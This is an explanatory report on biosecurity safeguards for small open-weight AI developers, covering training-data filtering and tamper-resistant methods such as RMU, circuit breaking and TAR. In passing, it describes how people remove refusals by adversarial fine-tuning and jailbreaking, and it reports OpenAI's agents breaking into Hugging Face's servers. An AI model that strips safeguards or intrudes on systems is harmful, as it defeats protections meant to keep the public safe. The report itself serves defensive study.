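# Filtered training data and tamper-resistant safeguards as public goods for small open-weight AI developers

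## Why safeguards at the point of use fail for open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek in China publish the weights of their leading models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep those of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. The difference matters for biosecurity, the effort to keep people from causing outbreaks accidentally or deliberately. A company that runs its model as a service can monitor what users ask and block some of the answers, but it can't monitor or block anything on copies that others run from published weights.

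Researchers have therefore built safeguards into the model itself. Some researchers remove dual-use biology (knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons) from the training data, and others train the model so that later modification has less effect. Both methods could matter most to small open-weight developers, the companies, university groups and nonprofits that release weights without a frontier laboratory's budget or safety staff. Whether these safeguards are good enough for them depends on several claims, the first of which concerns the point-of-use safeguards they would have to replace.

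### How developers train and release a model

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that represent what a model has learned, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. A current model has billions of them. Given a text, a language model uses its weights to compute a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a corpus of often trillions of tokens, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, the developer minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens xₜ of the corpus. The developer doesn't choose individual facts, and anything that helps predict the text can end up in the weights, so a corpus that includes virology papers tends to produce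 a model with some knowledge of virology. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests. The developer trains it further, usually on far less data, using example conversations and rewards for good answers. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and it requires only the weights, some data and suitable hardware. A hospital might fine-tune an open model on its discharge letters, while someone else might use the same procedure to restore what a safeguard removed or suppressed. Researchers call this second use adversarial fine-tuning.

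A developer releases an open-weight model by uploading its weights to a site such as Hugging Face, a popular public library of models, where other people copy them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, points out that nobody can recall those copies. Any safety work meant to reach every copy must therefore be done before release. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company that only sells access to its model has no such deadline, because it can keep changing the safeguards after launch.

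### Three protections, and what release does to them

Hosted models usually have three protections against misuse. The first is refusal training, a part of post-training in which the developer rewards the model for turning down dangerous requests. The second is deployment-time filtering, in which separate programs called input and output classifiers check the user's prompt before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. The third is account monitoring, in which the company looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's conversations and can close the account. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support work on biological weapons, and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards.

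Classifiers and account monitoring both depend on traffic that passes through the developer's servers. A person who runs a downloaded model on a private machine sends no such traffic. *The Open-Weight Problem*, The Counterfactual's explainer on biosecurity and open models, notes that the developer then typically has no log that would show misuse. The developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but the user decides whether to switch it on. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both favour open weights, also conclude in a joint paper for businesses that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" (quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*).

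Refusal training is different because it changes the weights themselves, so its effect is included in every download. It stops users who ask plainly and give up when refused, but it does much less against users willing to retrain the model. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and further training on a few examples can revive a hidden capability. If they are right, a model trained to refuse questions about a pathogen still contains the answers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute that tested filtering the training data as an alternative, quotes Jain and colleagues' finding at its opening.

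People routinely remove the safeguards from open-weight models. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for the term uploaders use for copies with refusals removed. Companies can also weaken safeguards unknowingly. According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a company may pass on a less protected model than the one it downloaded.

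Safeguards on hosted models have their own weakness, because they change over time. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how often models refuse dangerous biology questions and how often they answer harmless ones, tested four hosted models twice, some weeks apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score rose by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12, alongside changes in the safeguards around the models. Claude Opus 4.8's score held steady. But a company can also tighten a hosted model's filters within weeks, whereas the publisher of an open model cannot do that for copies already on other people's machines.

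### How capable and how guarded open models now are

These failures matter because open models can be capable in biology. RAND, an American policy research institute, tested several of them, and Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said in an October 2026 interview that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She said that removing their safeguards was cheap, close to trivial, and within the reach of many capable actors. She named neither the models nor the price, so her account is hard to compare with other results, but it comes from a team that did the tampering itself.

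In August 2026, the press reported on the nonprofit SaferAI's evaluation of one model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On cyber and biology tasks, the model trailed two closed ones, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, by just a few months. It refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

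GLM-5.2 looks less permissive in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, where it scored 33.4% on refusing dangerous biology questions. The two results may be compatible, since dual-use tasks have legitimate uses and a model could accept all of them while still refusing some openly dangerous questions. "Refuses nothing" is probably too strong as a general description of GLM-5.2, but its score is still low. The best open-weight score on BioTIER was 47.1%, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 5.6%, while the most cautious model in the whole comparison refused almost all the dangerous questions.

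GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had held back to strengthen its controls, did no better in a test of cybersecurity requests. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), it refused none of the requests to demonstrate or exploit a software flaw, while five of the seven closed models refused all of them. Those five refused even the 157 lower-risk requests for a demonstration, so their perfect refusal record does not show good judgement. The test did not directly measure how models handle biology requests.

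For someone who holds the weights, such refusal scores describe only the model's behavior before any attempt to remove its safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, says in its full assessment of GLM-5.2 that a user who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well they resist clever prompts.

How much capability escapes control in this way depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on the group's general capability index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The general lag shows little sign of closing, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes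 an October 2025 estimate of around three months.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AISI reported a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. None of these figures is specific to biology. If they apply there even roughly, a safeguard that exists only on hosted models only delays access to a given level of capability by some months.

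When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it did not assume that their refusals would hold. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and then tested it. The retrained model fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level for biology. That reassurance depended on the model's limited capability, so it weakens as open models improve. By April 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, against 147.3 for o3 and 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b. The uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and o3 overlap and the index measures general ability, so this does not show that Kimi K2.6 is dangerous in biology. But it suggests that developers of the most capable open models can no longer assume their models are safely behind o3.

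Most small open-weight developers are far from that frontier. The models in these tests come from large companies, and a university group that trains a modest model from scratch may release something too weak to help anyone do harm. The results apply more directly to small developers who fine-tune one of the large open models and publish the new weights, because the new model inherits both the original's knowledge and its weak safeguards.

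Guerra also warns against treating a model's answer as a weapon. She told RAND's interviewer that getting information from a model is one small step, and that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test an agent, and turn it into something usable. There are technical and operational barriers throughout this process, and few people want to attempt it. Researchers cannot easily test how much a model would help from beginning to end, so they rely on partial measures. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she added that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

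The strategy from Guerra's team, which RAND (2026) published in August, relies on nine measures. Safeguards for open models are one of them, and others include screening customers who order biological materials and responding faster to outbreaks. Guerra expects model safeguards to stop a lone actor at best, not a state with a weapons programme. That is a modest but fair standard for the tools a small developer might use.

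### The claim in five premises

Rules and norms designed with hosted services in mind tend to rely on the developer being able to filter prompts and monitor accounts. A small developer that publishes weights can do neither, so these rules may exclude it however careful it is.

This complaint has some support. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing safety testing practice was largely built for closed models. But their review also gives regulators a reason for suspicion. Of the 37 families of open-weight models they reviewed, only one had an evaluation that met all four of the approaches they propose, and most met none.

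Shutting out open developers would also have drawbacks. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that open weights give startups, educators and governments tools they could not otherwise get. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model directly. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open models for part of its investigation because the guardrails on closed models had flagged the work as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that openness was at least as likely to have the opposite effect on safeguards.

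Shared safeguards that act on the model itself look like a way out of this dispute. The hope is that they let small open-weight developers meet biosecurity expectations (legal duties, voluntary standards, or conditions set by a funder, host or customer) that deployment-time filters cannot satisfy. That claim needs five premises:

1. Deployment-time filters cannot protect released weights.
2. Filtering the training data removes the dangerous knowledge at little cost to the rest.
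3. The removal survives tampering.
4. Developers can share the tools, so that small developers can use them.
5. Those who set expectations would accept the result.

Premise 1 holds for the weights themselves. The best case against it begins with the many people who use open models through a website or cloud provider instead of downloading them. Whoever runs that service can filter and monitor it as Anthropic does with Claude, and the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper recommends that businesses hosting open models do this. Such a filter may well stop a lone novice who lacks the hardware or skill to run a large model, and model safeguards have the best chance against this kind of user.

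Filtering by hosts depends on every host choosing to do it, and the original developer has no power to make them. It also helps less over time, as people become able to run more capable models without a host. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Closed models are not tamper-proof either, as Guerra points out, but the company hosting one has a chance to notice a broken safeguard and repair it for every user at once. Mindgard, a security company, told CBS News that it needed a week to get Kimi K2.6 past its restrictions and make it produce dangerous material, including on bioweapons. If someone with worse intentions had done the same on a private machine, Moonshot could not have seen it or repaired the copy.

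## How a biothreat filter for training data works

If a developer deletes the documents about a subject before training, the model cannot learn facts from them. Premise 2 rests on this idea. Filtering could still fail if the model works out the missing facts from neighbouring subjects, or if the developer has to delete so much that the model gets worse at harmless tasks.

*Deep Ignorance* publicly tested the idea. The study appeared in August 2025, and ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, published a revised version in 2026. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google, had already mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains and publishes open models, suggests in its post about the study that competition and the risk of copyright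 lawsuits keep companies from sharing these details.

Building such a filter requires deciding which knowledge to remove, called the forget domain, and which to keep, called the retain domain. For its forget domain, the team used biothreat proxy knowledge, which is relatively harmless dual-use biology closely related to the dangerous kind. Using this instead of truly dangerous information let the team publish much more about its data and results. The examples came from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), an earlier project by Li and colleagues (2024), which supplied 24,453 papers on dual-use topics for the forget domain and 66,360 papers on general biology for the retain domain.

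### From keyword list to classifier

The filter removed a harmless news report about oil prices, which covered a production decision by the exporters' group OPEC+ and fears that the Omicron variant of the coronavirus would reduce demand for crude. The steps that led to its removal show how the filter works and how it goes wrong.

The procedure starts with a blocklist of 6,178 terms. To build it, the team gave 15,231 dual-use papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and asked for the scientific terms in each paper that rarely occur in ordinary text. It kept other dual-use papers back to test the filter. The team then asked the same model whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, it dropped terms that were too common in general biology, keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in dual-use papers. The list still contains some broad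 entries, such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "vertebrate cells".

Ordinary software searches every document for these terms and sends any document with two or more to a classifier. The rest stay in the corpus without further checks, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did. The oil report must have contained at least two of the terms, presumably because of its passages on the virus.

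The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classifying text. The team fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of which contained proxy knowledge. The documents included web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. The team also used another Llama model to rewrite scientific papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, because the same knowledge can appear in those forms too.

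For each document, the classifier computes a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the text contains proxy knowledge. It can process 8,192 tokens at a time. The software therefore cuts longer documents into chunks, and one high-scoring chunk is enough to remove the whole document. As a rule, the filter removes a document d when

n(d) ≥ 2 and max s(c) > τ,

where n(d) is the number of blocklist terms in the document, s(c) is the classifier's score for chunk c, and τ is the threshold, which the team set at 0.0105. The oil report was short enough to fit in one chunk, so a score just above 1% would have been enough to delete it.

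*Deep Ignorance* gives three invented examples of how the filter should work. A sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus contains no listed term, so the filter keeps it. A reminder to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens goes to the classifier, which clears it. A sentence that begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen also goes to the classifier, and the filter deletes it.

### Errors in both directions

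The oil report is a false positive, a harmless document that the filter removes. A false negative is a document with proxy knowledge that the filter lets through. Engineers describe the balance between these errors with precision, the share of flagged documents that really belong to the forget domain, and recall, the share of forget-domain documents that the filter flags:

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN),

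where TP is the number of correctly flagged documents, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives.

The team tested the blocklist on a labelled set of papers, rewritten papers and web pages. It missed about 2 in 100 documents with proxy knowledge (98.2% recall), and more than half of what it flagged was harmless (44.0% precision). Precision was 58.3% on a set without the web pages.

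These rates may not hold for a real corpus. More than a third of the labelled documents contained proxy knowledge, a far higher share than one would expect on the web, and the team did not measure the filter's accuracy on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. If 1% of the 410 million pretraining documents contained proxy knowledge, even a 2% miss rate would let about 80,000 of them past the blocklist.

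The classifier's threshold sets the balance between deleting harmless documents and missing relevant ones. At 0.5, the filter would delete a flagged document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge. The team preferred wrong deletions to misses, so it chose a much lower threshold, 0.0105. If the scores were accurate probabilities, that would mean accepting up to about 94 wrong deletions to catch one document with proxy knowledge, since (1 − 0.0105) / 0.0105 ≈ 94.

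Adding a classifier to the blocklist greatly reduces how much text the filter deletes. In the pretraining corpus, 8.42% of documents contained two or more blocklisted terms, but with the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, the filter deleted only 0.94%. The classifier therefore scored roughly nine in ten of the flagged documents as probably harmless. The team published a model trained on this lightly filtered corpus but left that model out of its results table, so it is unclear whether deleting less than 1% would have been enough.

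Random samples of deleted documents show what the filter removes by mistake. Some losses hardly matter, such as an encyclopedia page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, or a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. The filter also deleted medical texts, including a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. Texts like these may overlap with the forget domain, but doctors and medical researchers would want a model that can answer questions about their contents.

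### Three versions of one model

The team trained the same model several times, changing only the data, to find out how the filter affects it. Each version has 6.9 billion parameters, uses the same design as Pythia 6.9B, an earlier open model from EleutherAI, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, a large collection of English web pages. The remaining 50 billion were used for annealing, a final phase of training on better or more specialised material. Half of the annealing data was also web pages, about 30% was academic text and encyclopedia articles, and about 20% was instructions and questions with answers.

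The unfiltered version trained on all the documents. For the version with the strong filter, the team used only the blocklist and deleted every document containing two or more of its terms. This removed about 35 million pretraining documents (8.42%) and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

The weak filter is the same as the strong one during pretraining. The team added the classifier only in annealing, where it cleared almost half of the flagged documents and reduced the deletions to 4.96%. The team then replaced the deleted documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so that the amount of science in the data stayed about the same. Another version used both the blocklist and the classifier in pretraining and annealing.

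Because filtering removes text, training the filtered models on 550 billion tokens meant using a small part of their data twice. The training was otherwise identical, so differences between the models should come from the filter or from chance variation between training runs.

### A test that rewards guessing

The team measured proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology test from the WMDP project. Subject-matter experts developed its 1,273 four-choice questions, which cover virology, the history of bioweapons, methods for altering viruses and related topics. One question requires picking the viral vector (a virus that carries genes into cells) that works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. This is dual-use knowledge, which a student of gene therapy would also need.

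A high score on WMDP-Bio does not necessarily show biothreat knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, probably because question writers tend to word the correct answer more carefully, which makes it longer. Language models also find such patterns. Three larger models that were given only the answers, without the questions, still scored between 50% and 55%. The unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 52.8% with the questions.

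This is a serious problem for a study of filtering, because a filter cannot remove a model's ability to guess from the wording of an answer. The team made two corrected tests. For the multiple-choice version, it dropped the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone, which left 868. Some shortcuts probably remain, because questions that only two of the three models guessed stayed in.

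The other version is a cloze test, in which the model never sees the four answers side by side. The software adds one answer at a time to the question and calculates how probable the model finds it:

score(a) = (1/|a|) · Σ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where q is the question, a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, and |a| is the answer's length. Dividing by the length keeps long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This cannot work for options such as "both A and C", so the team left out 197 questions and kept 1,076.

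### What the filtered models knew

The table gives the scores from *Deep Ignorance* in per cent. On the WMDP-Bio tests, lower scores are better, and random guessing would give 25%. MMLU contains exam questions on 57 subjects, from law to virology, and PIQA tests physical common sense. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

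| Version | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 |

The filters worked almost completely on the cloze test. The unfiltered model scored 11 points above chance, while all three filtered models scored within 2 points of chance. With 1,076 questions, the random error is about 1.3 points, so the filtered models' scores are hard to tell apart from guessing.

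The multiple-choice result is weaker. The weak filter halved the model's lead over chance, from 18 points to 9, but the model still scored 34% on 868 questions, which is clearly better than guessing. The remaining lead could come from documents the filter missed, related biology it left in, or shortcuts that remain in the questions. The cloze result suggests shortcuts, because real knowledge should help there too, but cloze questions are also harder for models of this size. The same model scored 41% on the original 1,273 questions, so the uncorrected test would make the filter look much less effective.

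The filtered model might also have scored lower because the deleted documents included many quizzes, leaving it less familiar with the format. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weak filter further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those that the blocklist flagged. Both improved by about 2 points on the corrected multiple-choice test, and the gap between them stayed at almost 10 points. This suggests that the filtered model's lower score reflects missing knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the format.

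Filtering did little harm to general knowledge. The MMLU score fell by 0.1 points with the weak filter, while the other scores rose, and by 1.7 points with the strong filter. The abstract of *Deep Ignorance* reports no observed damage to unrelated abilities, but EleutherAI's post about the study seems to describe the results more fairly. It acknowledges slight regressions on MMLU with the strong filter and calls the weak one the most effective. Both versions that used only the blocklist in annealing lost about 1.7 points on MMLU, which suggests that crude filtering does more harm in this final, science-heavy phase.

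In the table, the LAMBADA score rises by 7 points with the weak filter, but there is no obvious reason why deleting biology should cause that. The team published one model per version, so a difference of a point or two may reflect chance or a side effect of the replacement documents. A real loss of that size could also go unnoticed.

The effect on benign biology is less certain. *Deep Ignorance* describes the effects on general abilities as minor, but it shows the scores on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions only as bars in a chart, without numbers. The overall MMLU score is little help because only four of its 57 subjects are biological. If all subjects counted equally, a loss of 10 points in each of those four would lower the total by 0.7 points.

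The choice of questions also favours the filter. The team left virology and medical genetics out of the benign set because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That makes sense for measuring side effects outside the forget domain, but it means the team didn't count a loss in ordinary clinical virology as a side effect, although the filter deleted papers on viral diseases. A developer of a general chatbot may not mind such a loss, but a university group that wants a model for infectious-disease research probably would, and it should test the filtered model on its own tasks first.

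The team also tried teaching the model false biology. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to rewrite the dual-use papers with incorrect content, and mixed the results into the annealing data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the proxy scores, which it was meant to lower. The team suspects that the texts made the model more familiar with the vocabulary of biology, which helped it guess.

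### What filtering costs

The team estimates that filtering added 0.83% to the computation needed for training. That figure counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations that a processor performs. The usual estimate for training is 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The team measured 8.32PD, mainly because it repeated some calculations to save memory:

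8.32 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs.

Building and running the version of the filter that uses the classifier in both phases of training took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.83% of the training compute. About half of the filter's compute went into generating rewritten documents to train the classifier, and less than a third went into running the classifier over the data from both phases. The weak filter needed 0.61% of the training compute. The strong filter runs no classifier, so a developer who already had the blocklist could apply it with ordinary processors.

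A developer who rents hardware pays for time, however. The full filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100s, the graphics processors (GPUs) that the team also used for training. That is about 2,880 GPU-hours. One complete training run took 15,632 GPU-hours, or about 5 days on 128 H100s, according to the study's appendix. Filtering therefore took about 18% as many GPU-hours as training.

The two measures differ so much because a GPU can be occupied without calculating much. During training, each H100 performed 558 trillion operations per second on average, a little over half its theoretical maximum. At that speed, the filter's calculations would take only about 130 GPU-hours. But the FLOP estimate leaves out the blocklist search, which runs on ordinary processors. Software also has to load and sort hundreds of millions of documents and feed them to a small classifier, which makes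 it hard to keep a large GPU busy. The study does not break down the 1.5 days, so the exact causes are uncertain, but a better-organised run could probably be much shorter.

At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per H100-hour, the filtering run would cost $7,200 and one training run about $39,000. Each extra dollar in the hourly price adds $2,880 to the cost of filtering. If the GPUs ran as efficiently as in training, the filter's calculations would cost about $330. The team's contract for all its pretraining runs, which included several versions of the model, came to $476,000.

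The percentage also depends on the size of the model, because filtering a corpus takes the same amount of computation whether the developer then trains a small model on it or a large one. With the same 550 billion tokens, the filter would add about 0.08% to the computation for a model with 70 billion parameters, but almost 6% for one with 1 billion. Small developers tend to train small models, so the headline figure is somewhat too low for them. Even so, most groups that can pay for pretraining can afford the few thousand dollars that filtering costs.

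These figures exclude the cost of the labelled papers. Li and colleagues reported spending more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover areas outside biology. The team could reuse that work, but a developer filtering a subject that has no such collection would have to pay experts to assemble one, which could easily cost more than the computing.

### How far the results reach

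The team used dual-use papers to build the blocklist and train the classifier, and these included the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. The filter therefore targeted almost exactly the knowledge that the test measures, which probably makes the results look better than they would elsewhere. It may work less well on dangerous knowledge that appears in other kinds of sources or uses other terms. The team also trained the classifier only on English text, and it seems to have handled translation exercises poorly, so a developer with a multilingual corpus would need to adapt it.

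WMDP-Bio uses multiple-choice questions to test for background knowledge that would be useful for harm. A model that fails the test lacks some of this knowledge, which is good evidence of reduced risk, but the size of the reduction is unknown. The test does not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, which might depend on interpreting images, using software tools or guiding a person through practical work.

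The models were weak for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered version passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of its budget on filtering experiments. On the corrected multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 43%, while OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size, scored 58% and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct almost 65%. The filters therefore had less knowledge to suppress than they would in a competitive model. A model that learns more efficiently might also learn more from the few hazardous documents the filters miss, or infer more from the general biology that remains. The team tested only one model size and lists the effect of scale as a question for future work.

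The team also skipped the usual post-training, including separate instruction tuning, though the annealing data did contain instructions and answers. A developer who adds instruction tuning needs to filter the tuning data too, since a few carelessly chosen examples could bring back some of what the pretraining filter removed.

Filtering also seems to suit some risks better than others. Researchers found that removing toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behavior. The team hypothesizes that filtering works better for virology because answering a virology question requires precise facts, which appear in only a small part of the corpus. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so developers can't prevent it by deleting a small set of documents. The hypothesis fits the evidence so far and makes biology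 one of the more promising areas for filtering.

Premise 2 therefore holds reasonably well for models of this size and quality. The filter removed most of the measurable proxy knowledge and did little damage to general abilities, though the harm to the models' usefulness in infectious-disease medicine remains largely unmeasured. The filtered models also resisted adversarial fine-tuning better than models with other safeguards, but they could still use dual-use information that a user put in the prompt. A developer can only filter data before pretraining, so someone who starts from another group's published weights has to rely on that group's choices or try to remove the knowledge afterwards.

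## Safeguards added after pretraining

A small developer usually starts from a model that someone else pretrained, such as one of Meta's Llama models. That model has already learned any dual-use biology in its training data, but the developer can train it further until it no longer shows the knowledge. This takes very little data. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such methods, using 1,600 short passages of text on the knowledge to suppress and up to 1,600 on the knowledge to preserve. That is at most about 1.6 million tokens, whereas each model in *Deep Ignorance* was trained on 550 billion.

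The low price matters only if the safeguard lasts. Premise 3 is that the removal of dangerous knowledge survives tampering, and testing this requires defining "survives."

### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is the smallest budget that restores a given capability without ruining the model. In symbols,

R = min { cost(a) : K(a(θ)) ≥ k and U(a(θ)) ≥ u },

where θ stands for the published weights, a for a way of modifying them, and a(θ) for the modified model. K is the model's score in the forget domain, U is its general usefulness, and k and u are the levels an attacker needs. For a model that scored 70% on WMDP-Bio before the safeguard, a tester might set k at 60% and require that U fall by no more than a tenth.

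The condition on U is needed because a model that picks the right answers but can no longer write a coherent paragraph is of little use to an attacker. Developers need a similar condition. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that overwriting the weights with noise would give strong tamper resistance but a useless model. The paper also sets an upper limit on the attack budgets worth considering, because an attacker who could pay for a large fraction of pretraining could train an unprotected model instead.

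Nobody can calculate R exactly, because a ranges over every possible modification. Testers try a limited set of attacks, A, and find the cheapest one that works. The minimum over part of a set is never lower than the minimum over the whole set, so

R ≤ R_A.

Testing can therefore prove that a safeguard is weak but not that it is strong, because if every attack in A fails, the attacks may just be poor. A claim of resistance is only as good as the strongest attack used to test it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recommends bounded claims like those made for household safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

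Researchers usually state the budget in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the software processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. Steps are easy to count, but one team's batches may contain many times more text than another's, which makes step counts hard to compare.

### RMU

Each layer of a model turns every token in a text into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's weights so that the activations become useless when the text is about the forget domain. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024) introduced both RMU and the WMDP test.

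The developer first collects forget text and retain text, and keeps an unchanged copy of the model for comparison. The software then draws a random direction u, which stays the same throughout. When the model reads forget text, training pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards c·u, where the number c sets how far they move. When it reads retain text, training holds the activations close to those of the unchanged copy. Together, following the formula in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the developer minimises

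L = E‖h_θ(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · E‖h_θ(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

where h_θ and h₀ are the activations of the trained model and the unchanged copy, x_f and x_r are forget and retain texts, E is an average over texts, and α sets how much preservation counts.

An early version of the method, called CUT, chose a more meaningful direction by comparing the model's activations when it was told it was an expert in a subject with those when it was told it was a novice. It then pushed the activations towards the novice ones. Li and colleagues found that they needed to update only three neighbouring layers, which saved enough memory to treat a model with 34 billion parameters.

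They also found that CUT worked better with general encyclopedia text as retain data than with biology papers, because papers too close to the forget domain retaught the model some of it. Using general text gives the model's knowledge of harmless biology less direct protection from unlearning. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects on related grounds that RMU disturbs all features of the activations alike, even though wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap there.

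### Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training

Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, has no fixed target. Training turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, so that

cos(h_θ(x_f), h₀(x_f)) ≈ 0,

and a second part of the training preserves the activations on other text. The idea is that the model starts to process a harmful request, loses the thread and cannot finish a useful answer.

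*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) compares circuit breaking with a probe that reads the model's activations and stops the model when it detects harmful content. Someone with the weights could leave the probe out, but circuit breaking is built into the weights and so comes with every download. The paper also reports that dropping examples of ordinary refusals from the training text used to preserve the model's existing behavior made the model relatively more robust but weakened its other abilities.

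Latent adversarial training can reinforce either approach. Developers disturb the model's activations during training to bring out the unwanted behavior, and train the model to suppress it anyway. They hope the model will then also withstand attacks they did not foresee.

### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues simulated tampering during training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with an ordinary safeguard similar to RMU. It then fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as an attacker might, measures how much this weakens the safeguard, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. For biology, the team repeated this for 750 rounds, each with simulated attacks of 64 steps.

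The developer chooses the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E_a[L_TR(a(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain).

In the part weighted by λ_TR, a is a simulated attack, a(θ) is the tampered copy, and E_a is the average over the attacks in the training set. D_TR is text from the forget domain. The loss L_TR is low when the tampered copy is uncertain about that text. More exactly, it is the negative entropy of the model's predictions,

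L_TR = Σ p(v) log p(v),

averaged over the text, where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to v as the next token. It reaches its lowest value when the model considers every token equally likely.

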